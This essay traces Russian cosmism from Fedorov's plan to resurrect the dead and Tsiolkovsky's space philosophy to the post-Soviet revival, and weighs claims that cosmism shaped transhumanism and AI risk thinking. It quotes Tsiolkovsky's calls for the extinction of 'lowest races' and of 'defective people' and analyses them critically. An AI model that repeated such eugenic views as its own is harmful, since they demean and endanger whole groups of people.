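# How cosmist ideas about conquering death and space shaped AI risk discourse

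## What did the Russian cosmists believe?

Russian cosmism, a loose body of thought that began in the late nineteenth century, held that humanity should abolish death, control nature and settle the universe. It began with Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome ageing and other biological limits, later held similar hopes, and some of them founded the study of whether advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. This is why writers on AI bring up Fedorov. The Latecomer's *Uncommon Tasks*, for example, sets cosmism beside longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time.

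The name "Russian cosmism" came into use only about 1970, and the people it covers had no common programme. e-flux's *Editorial—Russian Cosmism* (2018) describes their ideas as so divergent that they can look incoherent or delirious. The two most important, Fedorov and the rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, both wanted people to leave the Earth and live without death, but they meant very different things by this.

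### Fedorov's common task

Fedorov was the illegitimate son of a prince and a peasant woman, according to Young's *Russian Thought Lecture 9 Nikolai Fedorov and the Utopia of the Resurrected* (2013). He published nothing in his lifetime. Three years after his death, two disciples printed 480 copies of the first volume of his *Philosophy of the Common Task*, none of them for sale, according to the historian Asif Siddiqi's chapter in Betts and Smith's *Science, Religion and Communism in Cold War Europe* (2016). Of the sources used here, Siddiqi's chapter gives the fullest critical account of both men.

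Fedorov's argument begins with hunger, and *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* (Chepurin and Dubilet, 2023) places his main work in the context of the droughts and famines of 1876–80 and 1889–91. Socialists of the time asked why some people were rich and others poor, but Fedorov thought this question was too narrow. He believed that a "natural" poverty, mortality, lay beneath the "artificial" poverty of social classes, and he wrote that "as long as there is death, there is likewise poverty". In his view, nature makes room for each generation by removing the one before, and people copy nature when they fight one another for a living. He saw what Europeans called progress as the same displacement made to seem morally right, since it sets up sons as judges over their fathers, and he called it "true hell".

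Fedorov's argument is a weak explanation of poverty, because people who never died could still own the land that others needed. He also admitted that class divisions stood in the way of his project. The argument is stronger as a complaint about excluding the dead from justice. In his view, a society that treated all its living members justly would still have abandoned most of the people who ever existed, after building on what they left.

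Fedorov concluded from this complaint that people owe a debt to their ancestors. Each generation received life from the one before and must return the gift. Mourning was not enough to do this, so the living had to physically resurrect everyone who had died, which Fedorov called the common task. He based this idea on an unusual reading of his Orthodox Christian faith. Russian has similar words for rising from the dead and for raising someone else, and Dobieszewski explains that Fedorov centred his philosophy on the second. In Fedorov's view, people could not replicate Christ's own resurrection, but they could follow his example in raising Lazarus. Believers should therefore work to raise the dead rather than wait for the Last Judgement.

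The debt also rules out the living curing ageing only for themselves, an attitude Fedorov condemned as the egoism of a generation. In the extracts from the 1990 English translation collected as *Nikolay Fyodorov on Resurrection*, he writes that "for the living immortality is impossible without the resurrection of the dead".

Fedorov looked to science for a method of resurrection. He thought of death as the disintegration of a body into particles, so researchers would have to find the particles and put them back together. Many of them lay in the ground, and he wanted to move schools, museums and observatories to the cemetery. He also wanted to shift the centre of learning from the city to the village, because science in the cities served factories and armies. He objected to evicting peasants partly because a family that lost its fields also lost the ashes of its ancestors, which it needed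 to fulfil its duty to them. Other particles had spread through the universe, and people would have to travel to the Moon, the planets and the stars to recover them. Siddiqi notes that Fedorov accepted that the restored dead might not look like human beings.

The resurrected would need somewhere to live. The English economist Thomas Malthus had argued that population tends to outgrow the food supply. Fedorov accepted this and proposed settling other worlds, writing that to refuse "heavenly space" was to leave Malthus's problem unsolved. He thought resurrection and space travel depended on each other, because the generations could not all live at once without more room, and humanity needed the resurrected to take full possession of the heavens. Births would cease, so the population would be enormous but would stop growing. The most advanced aircraft he could point to was the balloon, which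 he recommended as a way to foster courage and ingenuity.

Fedorov called the engineering that his whole plan required the "regulation of nature". He opened one section of his book with the words "Nature—This is our enemy". He meant nature's blindness, since drought, disease and decay kill people without any purpose. Regulation meant turning the same forces towards keeping people alive. Controlling the weather came first, because it would secure the harvests. Fedorov reasoned that if sunspots influence the weather, farming has to take in the Sun and eventually the whole solar system. He also proposed to steer the Earth through space like a ship, with humanity as its crew. Chepurin and Dubilet warn against reading any of this as simple hostility to nature. Fedorov also called the common task natural, saying that nature had created it in people and became conscious of it through them.

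Fedorov held that taking part in the task was "the duty of all, without exception", and that people who were unable to work would first receive the abilities they lacked. Each person owed the debt because each descends from all the dead fathers. Fedorov also believed that people fought each other because they lacked a task large enough to absorb their energies, and a task that exempted some of them would leave the old divisions in place. Peasants were to become researchers, which would end the separation between those who think and those who labour.

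Siddiqi observes that a plan with no room for choice can be read as totalitarian. Fedorov would have denied this, because he thought a society dependent on "surveillance, coercion, and punishment" was immature, and he expected love to make people welcome the duty. But that reply works only if everyone comes to agree. It doesn't address what should happen to someone who understands the task and declines, or whether all the dead would want to return.

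### Tsiolkovsky's cosmic philosophy

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935) was a provincial schoolteacher who in 1903 published the mathematics of reaching space with liquid-fuelled rockets. His philosophical writings, which are far longer than his technical ones, rest on a claim about matter. He set out this claim as sixteen propositions in *Theorems of Life (As an Addendum and Clarification on Monism)* (2015), which he typed between 1928 and 1930.

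Tsiolkovsky argued that atoms feel. Humans, dogs, fish and insects plainly feel, he reasoned, and there is no obvious point at which feeling stops as one goes down the scale through bacteria and chemical compounds to single atoms. He also argued from monism, the doctrine that everything consists of one kind of substance. Since the matter in living bodies feels, all other matter must feel too, or the substance would not be one. He did not believe that atoms think or remember. He compared an atom in a stone to a gramophone record lying still, and an atom in a brain to a record being played.

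The second argument fails if feeling comes from how matter is arranged, just as the time a clock shows comes from how its wheels are arranged. Tsiolkovsky partly concedes this when he writes that the richness of a spirit depends on its mass and organisation. But his answer to death depends on the stronger claim.

If the atom is what really lives, as Tsiolkovsky believed, an animal's death only breaks up a combination of atoms. Those atoms may wait billions of years before they enter another organism, but they do not experience the wait, so one life seems to follow directly on the last. "Death is one of the illusions of a weak human mind", he wrote in a 1928 booklet. He accepted that nothing of a person's memory or character survives, since he considered the individual self an illusion too. But in the 1935 title essay of Tsiolkovsky's *The Cosmic Philosophy* (2024), he admitted that the men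 who start imperialist wars would enjoy the same future bliss as Galileo, and he called this "unpleasant".

Tsiolkovsky's reasons for leaving the Earth were more practical than Fedorov's. Siddiqi lists overpopulation, geological and cosmic dangers, and the eventual extinction of the Sun. Space also offered energy, and Tsiolkovsky calculated that the solar system could support two billion times as much energy and life as the Earth does. He expected people to live in artificial dwellings around the Sun and to unite under a president, the best person that science could select. He expected similar unions to form around other stars, where the inhabitants would watch neighbouring stars for signs of an explosion and move away in time. He thought humans would evolve in open space into a species able to live directly on sunlight, and eventually into a kind of immortal radiation.

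Tsiolkovsky believed this improvement required removing whatever was not perfect. He reasoned from the doctrine of atoms that any atom now in a contented human brain may later be in a suffering animal, so every atom has a selfish interest in a universe without suffering animals. He applied the same argument to people. In a piece finished in 1918 he wrote that "I do not desire to live the life of the lowest races", and named Black people and Indians as examples. He continued that the good of any atom, even one in a Papuan, "requires the extinction also of the lowest races of humanity" and, in the extreme case, of the most imperfect individuals within each race. In 1928 he called for a battle against the "procreation of defective people and animals".

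Tsiolkovsky took his racial ranking from the racism and eugenics of his day. His theory that atoms are sentient does not imply that a Papuan has a worse life than a Russian schoolteacher. But it gave him a reason to favor eliminating lives he judged inferior, because he believed this would benefit the atoms living them.

Tsiolkovsky applied the same rule to the rest of the universe. In the 1935 essay, the inhabitants of older planets visit worlds with primitive animal life, destroy it with as little pain as they can, and replace it with what he called their "perfect breed". He argued that this was not cruel, because it ended within days a misery that would otherwise last for millions of years. He thought the Earth had been spared because advanced worlds sometimes decline, so the higher beings leave a few promising planets alone in the hope that something new and better will grow there. He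 considered the Earth's pain too small to notice in the happiness of the whole universe. In a billion years, he wrote, nothing as imperfect as today's plants, animals and people would remain on Earth.

### Vernadsky and the Biocosmists

Vladimir Vernadsky (1863–1945), a geochemist who studied how living things alter the Earth's crust and air, is counted among the cosmists for his theory of the noosphere, the sphere of human thought. He developed the idea with the French thinkers Édouard Le Roy and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Epstein (2021), in Filosofia's *Cosmism*, summarises it as a sequence in which life grew out of the mineral Earth and became a geological force, and thought is now growing out of life and becoming another such force. Vernadsky shared Fedorov's wish to put natural forces to human use, and he headed a government commission on Russia's natural resources. But his theory does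 not involve raising the dead, and Epstein describes humanity's part in the noosphere as cooperation with nature.

The Biocosmists, an anarchist group of artists formed around 1920, had aims much closer to Fedorov's. They wanted to achieve immortality under the new Soviet order. They ran two short-lived journals, one called *Immortality*, and filled them mostly with poems about the fight against death. When Lenin died in 1924, they announced a programme to resurrect him. Siddiqi finds that they soon disbanded and had little influence on Soviet thinking about space.

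### Where they disagreed

Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky disagreed about what death is. Fedorov considered it the one real evil and believed that only labour could undo it. Tsiolkovsky saw no need for such a project because, as Epstein points out, he thought atoms were already immortal. Although he did not direct it at Fedorov, his view of the body also raises problems for Fedorov's method, which required a person's particles to carry that person's identity. Tsiolkovsky held that particles carry no memory. Living things also exchange their matter constantly, and by his reckoning a body replaces its atoms hundreds of times in a life. The particles in a grave have therefore belonged to many earlier creatures, and two ancestors may have equal claims on the same ones.

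Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky both wanted humanity to go into space. Fedorov wanted to recover the remains of the dead there and find room for the resurrected to live, while Tsiolkovsky wanted humanity to escape a dying Sun and fill the universe with better beings. Vernadsky's noosphere was primarily a stage in Earth's history.

The cosmists' plans left little to individual choice. Fedorov wanted everyone to take part and hoped that nobody would have to be forced. Tsiolkovsky preferred a chain of command. He argued in *Theorems of Life* that a society needs a single will just as an animal needs a single brain, and he blamed war on mankind being governed by many wills. The Biocosmists, who were anarchists, wanted to defeat death without such a ruler.

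Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky disagreed most about whether something better should replace humanity. Fedorov regarded the replacement of one generation by the next as the original wrong, and he planned to resurrect every ancestor of every people, including those Tsiolkovsky wanted to die out. Tsiolkovsky saw replacement as the way the universe got rid of suffering. Some of Fedorov's followers moved part of the way towards Tsiolkovsky's view. An essay in e-flux describes the 1920s writings of one such follower, Valerian Muravyov, who looked forward to redesigned bodies that would live by photosynthesis and barely feel gravity. He also imagined that people might one day stop giving birth and instead create new thinking beings together, as an orchestra produces a symphony.

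## Was cosmism ever a movement, and whom did it influence?

Muravyov really was a follower of Fedorov, but popular histories give Fedorov a much more famous follower, Tsiolkovsky. In their version, Fedorov taught the young Tsiolkovsky in a Moscow library and got him interested in space, and Tsiolkovsky's equations later led to Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. George Young writes in *Navigating Spaceship Earth* (2013) that Fedorov brought the penniless teenager stacks of reading, set him problems, gave him money and took the place of the university professors he could not study under. The editorial in e-flux calls Tsiolkovsky Fedorov's "library pupil". In 2011 the film-maker George Carey went further, crediting Fedorov with setting Russians on course for Yuri Gagarin's flight.

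According to Siddiqi's chapter in Betts and Smith, Tsiolkovsky's papers and the rocket engineers' writings support very little of the story that a plan to raise the dead lay behind the first journeys into space.

### Did Fedorov teach Tsiolkovsky?

Tsiolkovsky lived in Moscow from 1873 to 1876 and used the library where Fedorov worked. The story that the two became friends grew from a few lines in Tsiolkovsky's autobiography, published in 1939, four years after his death. In the printed text he says that he "met" a library employee who turned out to be the ascetic Fedorov, and that Fedorov had wanted to give him money. Siddiqi compared this with the pencil manuscript of 1934–35, in which Tsiolkovsky wrote only that he "noticed" the employee. Siddiqi concludes that the published versions contain added details and that the two men probably never spoke. He found no other mention of Fedorov in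 Tsiolkovsky's writings, published or private.

Tsiolkovsky could not have taken the idea from Fedorov's book either, because he published his first rocket equations about three years before the 480 copies of its first volume went out to a small circle. He probably heard of the book later. An early biographer who knew him well reported, on the family's word, that Tsiolkovsky had learned of Fedorov from magazine articles as an adult. The journalist Konstantin Altaisky claimed in the 1960s that Tsiolkovsky told him he had come across Fedorov's ideas some ten years after publication. Altaisky left it unclear whether he meant the first volume or the second, published in 1913, but in either case Tsiolkovsky had by then finished his main series of rocket papers, which ran until 1914.

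In 1911 Tsiolkovsky himself wrote that the novelist Jules Verne had cast "the first seeds of the idea" of exploring space with rockets. Siddiqi thinks the legend about Fedorov probably began with a newspaper piece by Viktor Shklovsky in 1971.

Tsiolkovsky's philosophy had other sources. Michael Hagemeister, in *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel* (2012), points to Carl du Prel, a Bavarian writer who in 1885 foresaw the end of the Earth and a "cosmic expansion" of human history that might save the achievements of earthly culture. Tsiolkovsky also owned two books by the biologist Ernst Haeckel, who taught a similar monism. After St Petersburg, his home town of Kaluga was Russia's most important centre of Theosophy, Helena Blavatsky's occult movement. Hagemeister adds that Tsiolkovsky's answer to death differed too much from Fedorov's for him to count as Fedorov's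 disciple.

### Did the philosophy reach the rocket engineers?

Tsiolkovsky did influence the Soviet space programme, through his mathematics and the popular science writers who spread it. Sergei Korolev, the designer behind Sputnik, read one of these writers, Yakov Perelman, and corresponded with him in the 1930s. Valentin Glushko, who designed the engines that put Gagarin into orbit, recalled that one of Perelman's books had sent him in the right direction. The engineers quoted Tsiolkovsky's technical work and called him a genius, and Perelman wrote Tsiolkovsky's biography. Siddiqi found no reference to Tsiolkovsky's happy atoms in any of their writings, and no published comment from the 1920s or 1930s on any of his philosophical booklets.

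Silence is poor evidence in a country that punished unorthodox belief. But Soviet writers of the 1920s could still publish on telepathy and the search for immortality, so an admirer of the booklets could have said so. Better evidence comes from the hundreds of memoirs that people from the space programme published in the 1990s. Many are highly critical of Stalin and of Marxism in general, and Siddiqi reports that none contains even a hint of a mystical motive. The writers had little left to hide by then, but they could not speak for Korolev, who had died by the late 1960s.

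Siddiqi goes slightly too far when he says there is no sign that the engineers were even aware of the philosophy. He describes a 1970 lecture in which Mikhail Tikhonravov, one of the programme's architects, mentioned in a footnote that Tsiolkovsky had justified the occupation of space in some unpublished manuscripts. So Tikhonravov knew of such writings by then. But the lecture was otherwise full of equations, and it came thirteen years after Sputnik.

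Siddiqi and Hagemeister agree on most of this but differ over Tsiolkovsky's motives. Hagemeister holds that esoteric hopes of redemption drove Tsiolkovsky's technical research. Siddiqi argues that most of the philosophy came after the equations, since the first of the booklets dates from 1914. The order of publication does not show what Tsiolkovsky was thinking in 1903, however, and Hagemeister quotes a 1911 passage in which Tsiolkovsky already expected humanity to achieve immortality. The philosophy may well have motivated Tsiolkovsky but not the people who used his work.

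### The readers they did have

Fedorov's influence lay mostly outside rocketry. Young notes that the philosopher Vladimir Solovyov regarded Fedorov as his master and spiritual father, and that Leo Tolstoy felt fortunate to have lived in the same century as him. But Medzibrodszky (2014), in *N. F. Fedorov's Place in Russian Intellectual History*, observes that Tolstoy respected Fedorov but could never accept his ideas. In the 1920s the poet Alexander Gorsky kept a small network of disciples together and wrote what was probably the only book on Fedorov in that decade.

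Fedorov's most prominent Soviet admirer was the novelist Maxim Gorky. He hated death and liked the idea of a society able to regulate nature, though he did not endorse the belief that people could become immortal. Gorky told Mikhail Kalinin, the nominal head of the Soviet state, Fedorov's saying that freedom without command over nature is like freeing the peasants without giving them land. *Izvestia* reported this in December 1928, in a short piece marking the centenary of Fedorov's birth. One of Fedorov's ideas had therefore reached the top of the Soviet state, but the saying concerned mastering nature and did not mention the dead or space.

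Gorky also exchanged letters with Tsiolkovsky, who sent him many of the philosophical booklets. Siddiqi found no record of Gorky's reaction to them. The poet Nikolai Zabolotsky read them avidly but, according to Hagemeister, thought that the immortality of matter would not satisfy anyone's wish to live on as an individual.

### How scholars assembled a tradition

None of these people called themselves Russian cosmists. The term seems to have first appeared in print in 1970, in Renata Galtseva's article on Vernadsky for a Soviet encyclopedia of philosophy. That year Nikolai Gavryushin, a young philology graduate, gave a paper on the history of "Russian cosmism" at a yearly conference on Tsiolkovsky in Kaluga, which drew self-styled mystics as well as historians.

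Svetlana Semenova did the most to turn the term "cosmism" into a tradition. According to Filosofia's *Semenova, Svetlana*, she was a specialist in French literature, preoccupied with Camus and Sartre, when she discovered Fedorov in 1972. The existentialists had treated death as permanent, something a person could only face bravely, but Fedorov proposed to abolish it. She edited the first mass edition of his writings in 1982 and ran a seminar on him from 1987 until her death in 2014. In 1993, she and her daughter, Anastasia Gacheva, compiled an anthology that presented seventeen thinkers as Russian cosmists.

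Semenova thought the seventeen shared a belief in "active evolution", the idea that humanity should direct its own development. She considered this a more precise name than cosmism, but it is also very broad. She admired the Frenchmen Henri Bergson and Teilhard de Chardin and the Indian philosopher Sri Aurobindo for related ideas, so the criterion does little to distinguish a Russian school. In a passage from his 2012 book that Medzibrodszky quotes, Young concedes that before the anthology, scholars did not generally group religious thinkers such as Nikolai Berdyaev with scientists such as Vernadsky. Medzibrodszky asks whether Semenova and Gacheva founded cosmism itself or only the study of it.

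Hagemeister is certain that cosmism is a typical "invention of a tradition", and he shows how historians have filled the gaps in its history. For example, one biographer of Tsiolkovsky placed him in a circle of Fedorov's disciples with Vernadsky and Muravyov, but Hagemeister says this circle never existed. Siddiqi thinks Vernadsky had probably never heard of Fedorov. Even Gavryushin changed his mind. In a 1993 article, he asked whether "Russian cosmism" had ever existed and described it as a Trojan horse for theosophists, occultists and Christian heretics.

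Young accepts that the cosmists did not see themselves as a coherent school and that their common themes are visible only in retrospect, but he thinks the themes are real. Young's *The Russian cosmists* describes a shared conviction that humanity was entering a new stage of evolution in which it had to manage the cosmos. An essay in e-flux likewise divides the current into a scientific and a religious branch, both going back to its founder, Fedorov. The Russian scholar Ilya Alexandrov objects in *The concept of Russian cosmism by Michael Hagemeister* that Hagemeister attacks a mixture put together in the late 1980s and fails to distinguish the major thinkers from one another.

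Alexandrov is right that a muddled revival does not discredit the writers it revived. But he also says that these writers shared no political programme and often held opposite views, which weakens the case for a movement. Members of a movement need to know of each other and think they are doing something together. Gorsky's network and the Biocosmists meet that standard, but both were tiny. The famous names on the longer list are grouped together only because later readers see similarities among them.

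### A national answer to transhumanism

The revival grew quickly once Soviet ideology collapsed. Terbish's *State Ideology, Science, and Pseudoscience in Russia* describes cosmism as one of the doctrines that re-emerged during perestroika, the reforms of the late 1980s, as possible replacements for that ideology. It was one of many esoteric ideas in circulation, and *The New Age of Russia* (Menzel, Hagemeister and Rosenthal, 2012) reports that 36 per cent of Russian non-fiction in the humanities in the 1990s dealt with occult or esoteric subjects. Some of the new cosmist organisations had ties to Pan-Slavist circles. In 1994 Vladimir Rubanov, deputy secretary of the Russian Security Council and a former KGB department head, proposed cosmism as a basis for Russia's national identity.

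According to an article in The Conversation, the Izborsky Club, a conservative think tank founded in 2012 and partly funded by the presidential administration, has taken up this idea. Its members use cosmism to argue that Russia can have advanced technology without Western liberalism. In November 2020 the club devoted an issue of its journal to the contrast between cosmism and transhumanism. In this account, transhumanists want to free the individual from human nature by merging people with machines, whereas cosmists seek the spiritual transformation of humanity and take the biblical promise of resurrection literally. The club calls its position "technocratic traditionalism". Its president, the novelist Aleksandr Prokhanov, also speaks of "Cosmism-Leninism" and holds that Lenin's industrial plans came from the cosmists' doctrine.

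The club has powerful supporters. In 2019, Prokhanov showed a film about his national mythology in the Russian parliament, and the air force has a strategic bomber named after the club. Valery Zorkin, the president of the Constitutional Court, quoted the philosopher Arseny Gulyga in a speech that year and spoke of "universal salvation" as part of the Russian people's destiny. Gulyga had edited the 1982 edition of Fedorov with Semenova. These gestures show that cosmist vocabulary is respectable among the Russian elite, but not that anybody bases policy on it.

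The contrast with transhumanism is only partly accurate as history. Fedorov did put duty to the dead above the freedom of the living, and some Western transhumanists who claim him as a forerunner leave this out. Alexandrov's *Russian cosmism and transhumanism* similarly argues that cosmism in general ties any new powers to moral perfection, while transhumanists reduce the mind to an electronic medium. But Tsiolkovsky wanted to redesign the human body and eventually leave it behind, and Hagemeister compares his "radiant" humanity to the roboticist Hans Moravec's hopes for minds freed from the body. Semenova welcomed computers as a step towards storing enough information to restore the dead. She also wanted the common task to unite people across all national divisions, so the Izborsky Club has taken over her tradition for a purpose she did not share. Prokhanov's claim about Lenin has even less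 support, since few people read Fedorov in the early Soviet years.

### Three grades of evidence

Claims about what later movements took from cosmism can go wrong in the same way as the Sputnik story, so it helps to distinguish three cases. *Direct transmission* is influence supported by documents, such as a citation, a letter, a translation or a record of shared membership. A *shared source* is an earlier author or tradition that both sides drew on, which explains a similarity without any contact between them. *Independent resemblance* is a similarity for which nobody has found a link or a shared source. This label is always provisional, because someone may still find one.

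These terms apply to particular ideas more than to pairs of people, and describing the relationship between Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky takes all three. Tsiolkovsky's idea of travelling into space by rocket is a case of direct transmission from Verne, whom he credited in print, but not from Fedorov.

A shared source better explains the hope of an immortal life in the heavens, since both men grew up with Christianity and tried to fit it to modern science. Hagemeister notes that the German rocket pioneers Hermann Oberth and Max Valier and the American John Parsons also mixed rocketry with the occult. He suggests, in what he admits is speculation, that all of them were drawn to the ancient picture of the sky as the home of the gods and the blessed.

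Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky also both gave overpopulation as a reason to settle other worlds. Fedorov took the problem from Malthus. Tsiolkovsky may have too, but until someone shows where he found it, the similarity doesn't count as evidence that Fedorov influenced him.

The printed "met" would not have changed any of these verdicts, because it would have established only that the shy teenager met the librarian. Direct transmission would still require some evidence that the librarian talked to him about space.

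## How could cosmist ideas have reached the West?

*The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality*, in New Lines Magazine, gives transhumanism an origin story similar to the Sputnik one. It describes the movement as "essentially Californian" today but traces its beginnings to Fedorov's bare room, and says many transhumanists regard him as their founding saint. They may have adopted him long after settling their beliefs, so his popularity does not show that he shaped those beliefs. Better evidence would be a book, a translation or a person that brought his ideas out of Russia early enough to influence the movement.

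Cosmist ideas that reached the West in the 1990s could only have added to a transhumanist movement that already existed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) gives the dates of three earlier developments. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 book. Robert Ettinger launched cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope of reviving them later, in 1962. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy*, a libertarian transhumanist magazine, in 1988.

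### Tsiolkovsky in translation

Robert Goddard in the United States and Hermann Oberth in Germany worked out the principles of rocket flight independently of Tsiolkovsky, and Oberth corresponded with him only after publishing his own book in 1923. The English translations came later, with one of Tsiolkovsky's novels appearing in 1960 as *Beyond the Planet Earth* and NASA issuing his technical works in the mid-1960s. English readers could then learn from him how people might live and grow food in orbit. The physicist Gerard O'Neill later acknowledged him and the British scientist J. D. Bernal as forerunners of his own work on space colonies.

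Tsiolkovsky's direct influence on the West was in engineering. He set out his ideas about sentient atoms and the painless destruction of imperfect life in booklets and typescripts, and the English versions of *Theorems of Life* and *The Cosmic Philosophy* date from 2015 and 2024. His fiction may have conveyed some of his outlook, since a story in which people move happily into space makes the move seem natural, but readers could get the same impression from Jules Verne or H. G. Wells. Counting Tsiolkovsky as a source of transhumanism, as well as of space habitats, would require evidence that a Western writer took a view of death or perfection from him.

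### The noosphere

The idea of the noosphere is easier to trace, though it moved in both directions between Russia and the West. Vernadsky lectured at the Sorbonne in 1922–23 on the chemistry of living matter. Le Roy built on these lectures, and in 1927 he introduced the word "noosphere" at the Collège de France, explaining that he had worked out the idea with his friend Teilhard, a Jesuit and palaeontologist. Vernadsky then adopted the French word. He recounted this history in an article that *American Scientist* published in English in 1945, but Teilhard's version of the idea became much better known.

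Vernadsky's ideas could have reached Huxley, who named transhumanism, through Teilhard, since Huxley wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*. But the evidence that Teilhard shaped Huxley's transhumanism is weak. *Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024), a history of transhumanist politics, traces Huxley's programme to genetics, eugenics and liberal internationalism, and he was writing about improving the species in the 1930s, long before he introduced Teilhard's book. He also doubted that people would settle space, and thought other planets were a matter for the remote future. He valued Teilhard for an idea that favoured staying on Earth. His introduction welcomed "the banal fact of the earth's roundness", because a closed globe would push humanity towards spiritual unity while an open cosmos would dilute it.

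The American physicist Frank Tipler took Teilhard's ideas in the opposite direction. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he argued that advanced civilisations might come to control the fate of the universe. If the universe collapsed, they could draw enough energy from the collapse to perform an infinite number of computations. Turchin and Chernyakov explain in *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead* that a mind with unlimited power could use these computations to resurrect everybody by simulating every possible human being.

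Tipler's proposal resembles Fedorov's common task of raising the dead, but done on a computer. Tipler cannot have taken the idea of resurrection from Vernadsky's noosphere, which did not include it. He more likely started from the Christian doctrine of a general resurrection, as Fedorov did. His book's subtitle mentions both God and the resurrection of the dead.

Bostrom says that the ideas of Teilhard and Tipler "have not caught on either among transhumanists or the larger scientific community". He adds that the universe now seems likely to expand for ever, which would rule out the collapse Tipler's theory needed. Bostrom is a good source on what transhumanists believed in 2005, since he had co-founded their main international association. His short account of the noosphere begins with Teilhard and does not mention Vernadsky. The word "noosphere" is a clear case of direct transmission, but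 it reached the transhumanists without its Russian history, and most of them did not adopt the ideas Teilhard attached to it.

### Soviet astronomers and the search for other civilisations

In 1962 the astrophysicist Iosif Shklovsky (not the Viktor Shklovsky who wrote about Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky in 1971) published a popular book on life in the universe. Carl Sagan added so much to the translation that it came out in 1966 under both their names, as *Intelligent Life in the Universe*. In 1971 Soviet and American scientists met at Byurakan in Armenia to discuss how to contact other civilisations. Shklovsky's former student Nikolai Kardashev attended, as did the physicist Freeman Dyson, Sagan and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence.

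No other route brought Russians and Americans so close together, but Dyson's idea of habitats around a star, which resembles Tsiolkovsky's dwellings around the Sun, traces back to British rather than Russian sources. Dyson proposed in 1960 that an advanced civilisation would surround its star with habitats to capture its light. He published this before Shklovsky's book came out, and he credited the idea to *Star Maker* (1937), a novel by the English philosopher Olaf Stapledon. According to Bell and Taillandier, Stapledon drew heavily on Bernal and the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane.

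The Soviet astronomers influenced later writing about AI. Alexey Turchin and Chernyakov classify future superintelligences using Kardashev's scale for ranking civilisations. Turchin has also written about the danger that a message from extraterrestrials might promise great benefits to anyone who runs the code it contains. Both ideas came directly from the search for alien civilisations, and neither depends on the belief that humanity has a duty to fill the universe or defeat death. Soviet astronomers may have absorbed that belief from Tsiolkovsky, whom their country celebrated as a hero, but showing this would require separate evidence.

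### Fedorov among the cryonicists

Fedorov's work was slow to appear in English. Émigré historians discussed him from 1948, translated extracts appeared in 1965, and a volume of selections followed in 1990, according to the reading list in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)*. Turing Church's *Nikolai Fedorov and technological resurrection, revisited* still reports no known complete English translation and recommends a French one from 2021.

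Ettinger's book on cryonics therefore came out before the extracts. He could have read about Fedorov in the émigré histories, but his argument doesn't depend on Fedorov's ideas. As Bostrom summarises it, medicine keeps advancing and chemical activity stops at low enough temperatures, so a frozen body can wait for doctors who know how to repair it. Benjamin Franklin had already wished to be preserved in a cask of Madeira and wake up a century later. Fedorov wanted to gather scattered particles instead, and he condemned people who sought immortality only for the living.

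Cryonicists seem to have discovered Fedorov afterwards. The bibliography in Fandom's *Nikolai Fyodorov* lists "N.F. Fedorov, Russian Come-Upist", a 1986 article by Ed Tandy in the *Venturist Voice*. In 1995 M. Soloviov acknowledged a debt to Fedorov in a piece for the magazine *Cryonics* on the "Russian trace" in the history of cryonics. In *The Federov File*, Perry (1996) reminded the magazine's readers of an earlier article on "the grandfather of immortalism". Croft (2025) reports that Perry's book *Forever for All* and Ettinger's *Youniverse* both refer to Fedorov.

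R. Michael Perry also wrote the encyclopedia entry, together with Charles Tandy, who is probably the Ed Tandy of 1986. Perry signed it with an email address at Alcor, an American cryonics organisation. He looked after its frozen patients for nearly four decades, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Mike Perry (1947–2026)*, and was frozen there himself after a vehicle struck and killed him in April 2026. English readers who look Fedorov up are therefore likely to begin with an account co-written by a man whose goal was similar to Fedorov's.

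Perry and Tandy's sympathies affect the entry in places. They link the revival of interest in Fedorov to cryonics, and they state as fact that he was the "teacher-mentor" of the young Tsiolkovsky, although Siddiqi's work on the manuscripts makes this very doubtful. But they also mention Fedorov's harshest critics and concede that he "is not well known in the West".

Tandy, an admirer of Fedorov, also links cosmism to the study of existential risk. He edited *Death and Anti-Death*, a collection in which Bostrom published a paper on the future of human evolution. Bostrom was writing his history of transhumanism at about the same time, yet he left Fedorov out of it.

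Western cryonicists sometimes knew more about Fedorov than their Russian acquaintances did. Best recounts in *1993 Trip to Russia* that he asked a former research chemist interested in cryonics about Fedorov, and the man had not heard of him. Mormon transhumanists also took up Fedorov. Lincoln Cannon (2007), in *Resurrecting Nikolai Fyodorovich Fyodorov*, calls him a precursor of transhumanism, particularly its Christian form, and Croft was reminded of the Mormon practice of baptising people on behalf of the dead. Mormons had a religious reason to care about the dead long before they read Fedorov.

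These readers are a case of direct transmission, since they name Fedorov and discuss his ideas. But most of them already wanted to defeat death when they found him. They gained an intellectual predecessor, and perhaps the idea that they should try to save people who had died without being frozen.

### Russian transhumanists and Alexey Turchin

Fedorov's influence is easier to see inside Russia. The anthropologist Anya Bernstein told Kuchinov, in *Anya Bernstein*, that when she visited the Moscow cryonics company KrioRus in 2013, the company advised her early on to include Fedorov's present-day followers in her research. She found that the two groups constantly argued and sometimes denounced each other, but were mutually dependent because they had no one else to talk to.

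Bernstein had read that cryonics was a typically American practice, described in terms of investment and insurance. The Russians she met talked more about kinship and care. They froze their relatives first, and even their pets, and said that the state ought to offer preservation to everyone. Fedorov would have approved of this concern for relatives, but people can want to bring back their relatives without having read him. Some of the Fedorovian language is also recent. Bernstein recalls that Mikhail Batin, a leading transhumanist, used to insist that the movement needed only biology, and a few years later began to describe transhumanism as a search for forms of cooperation.

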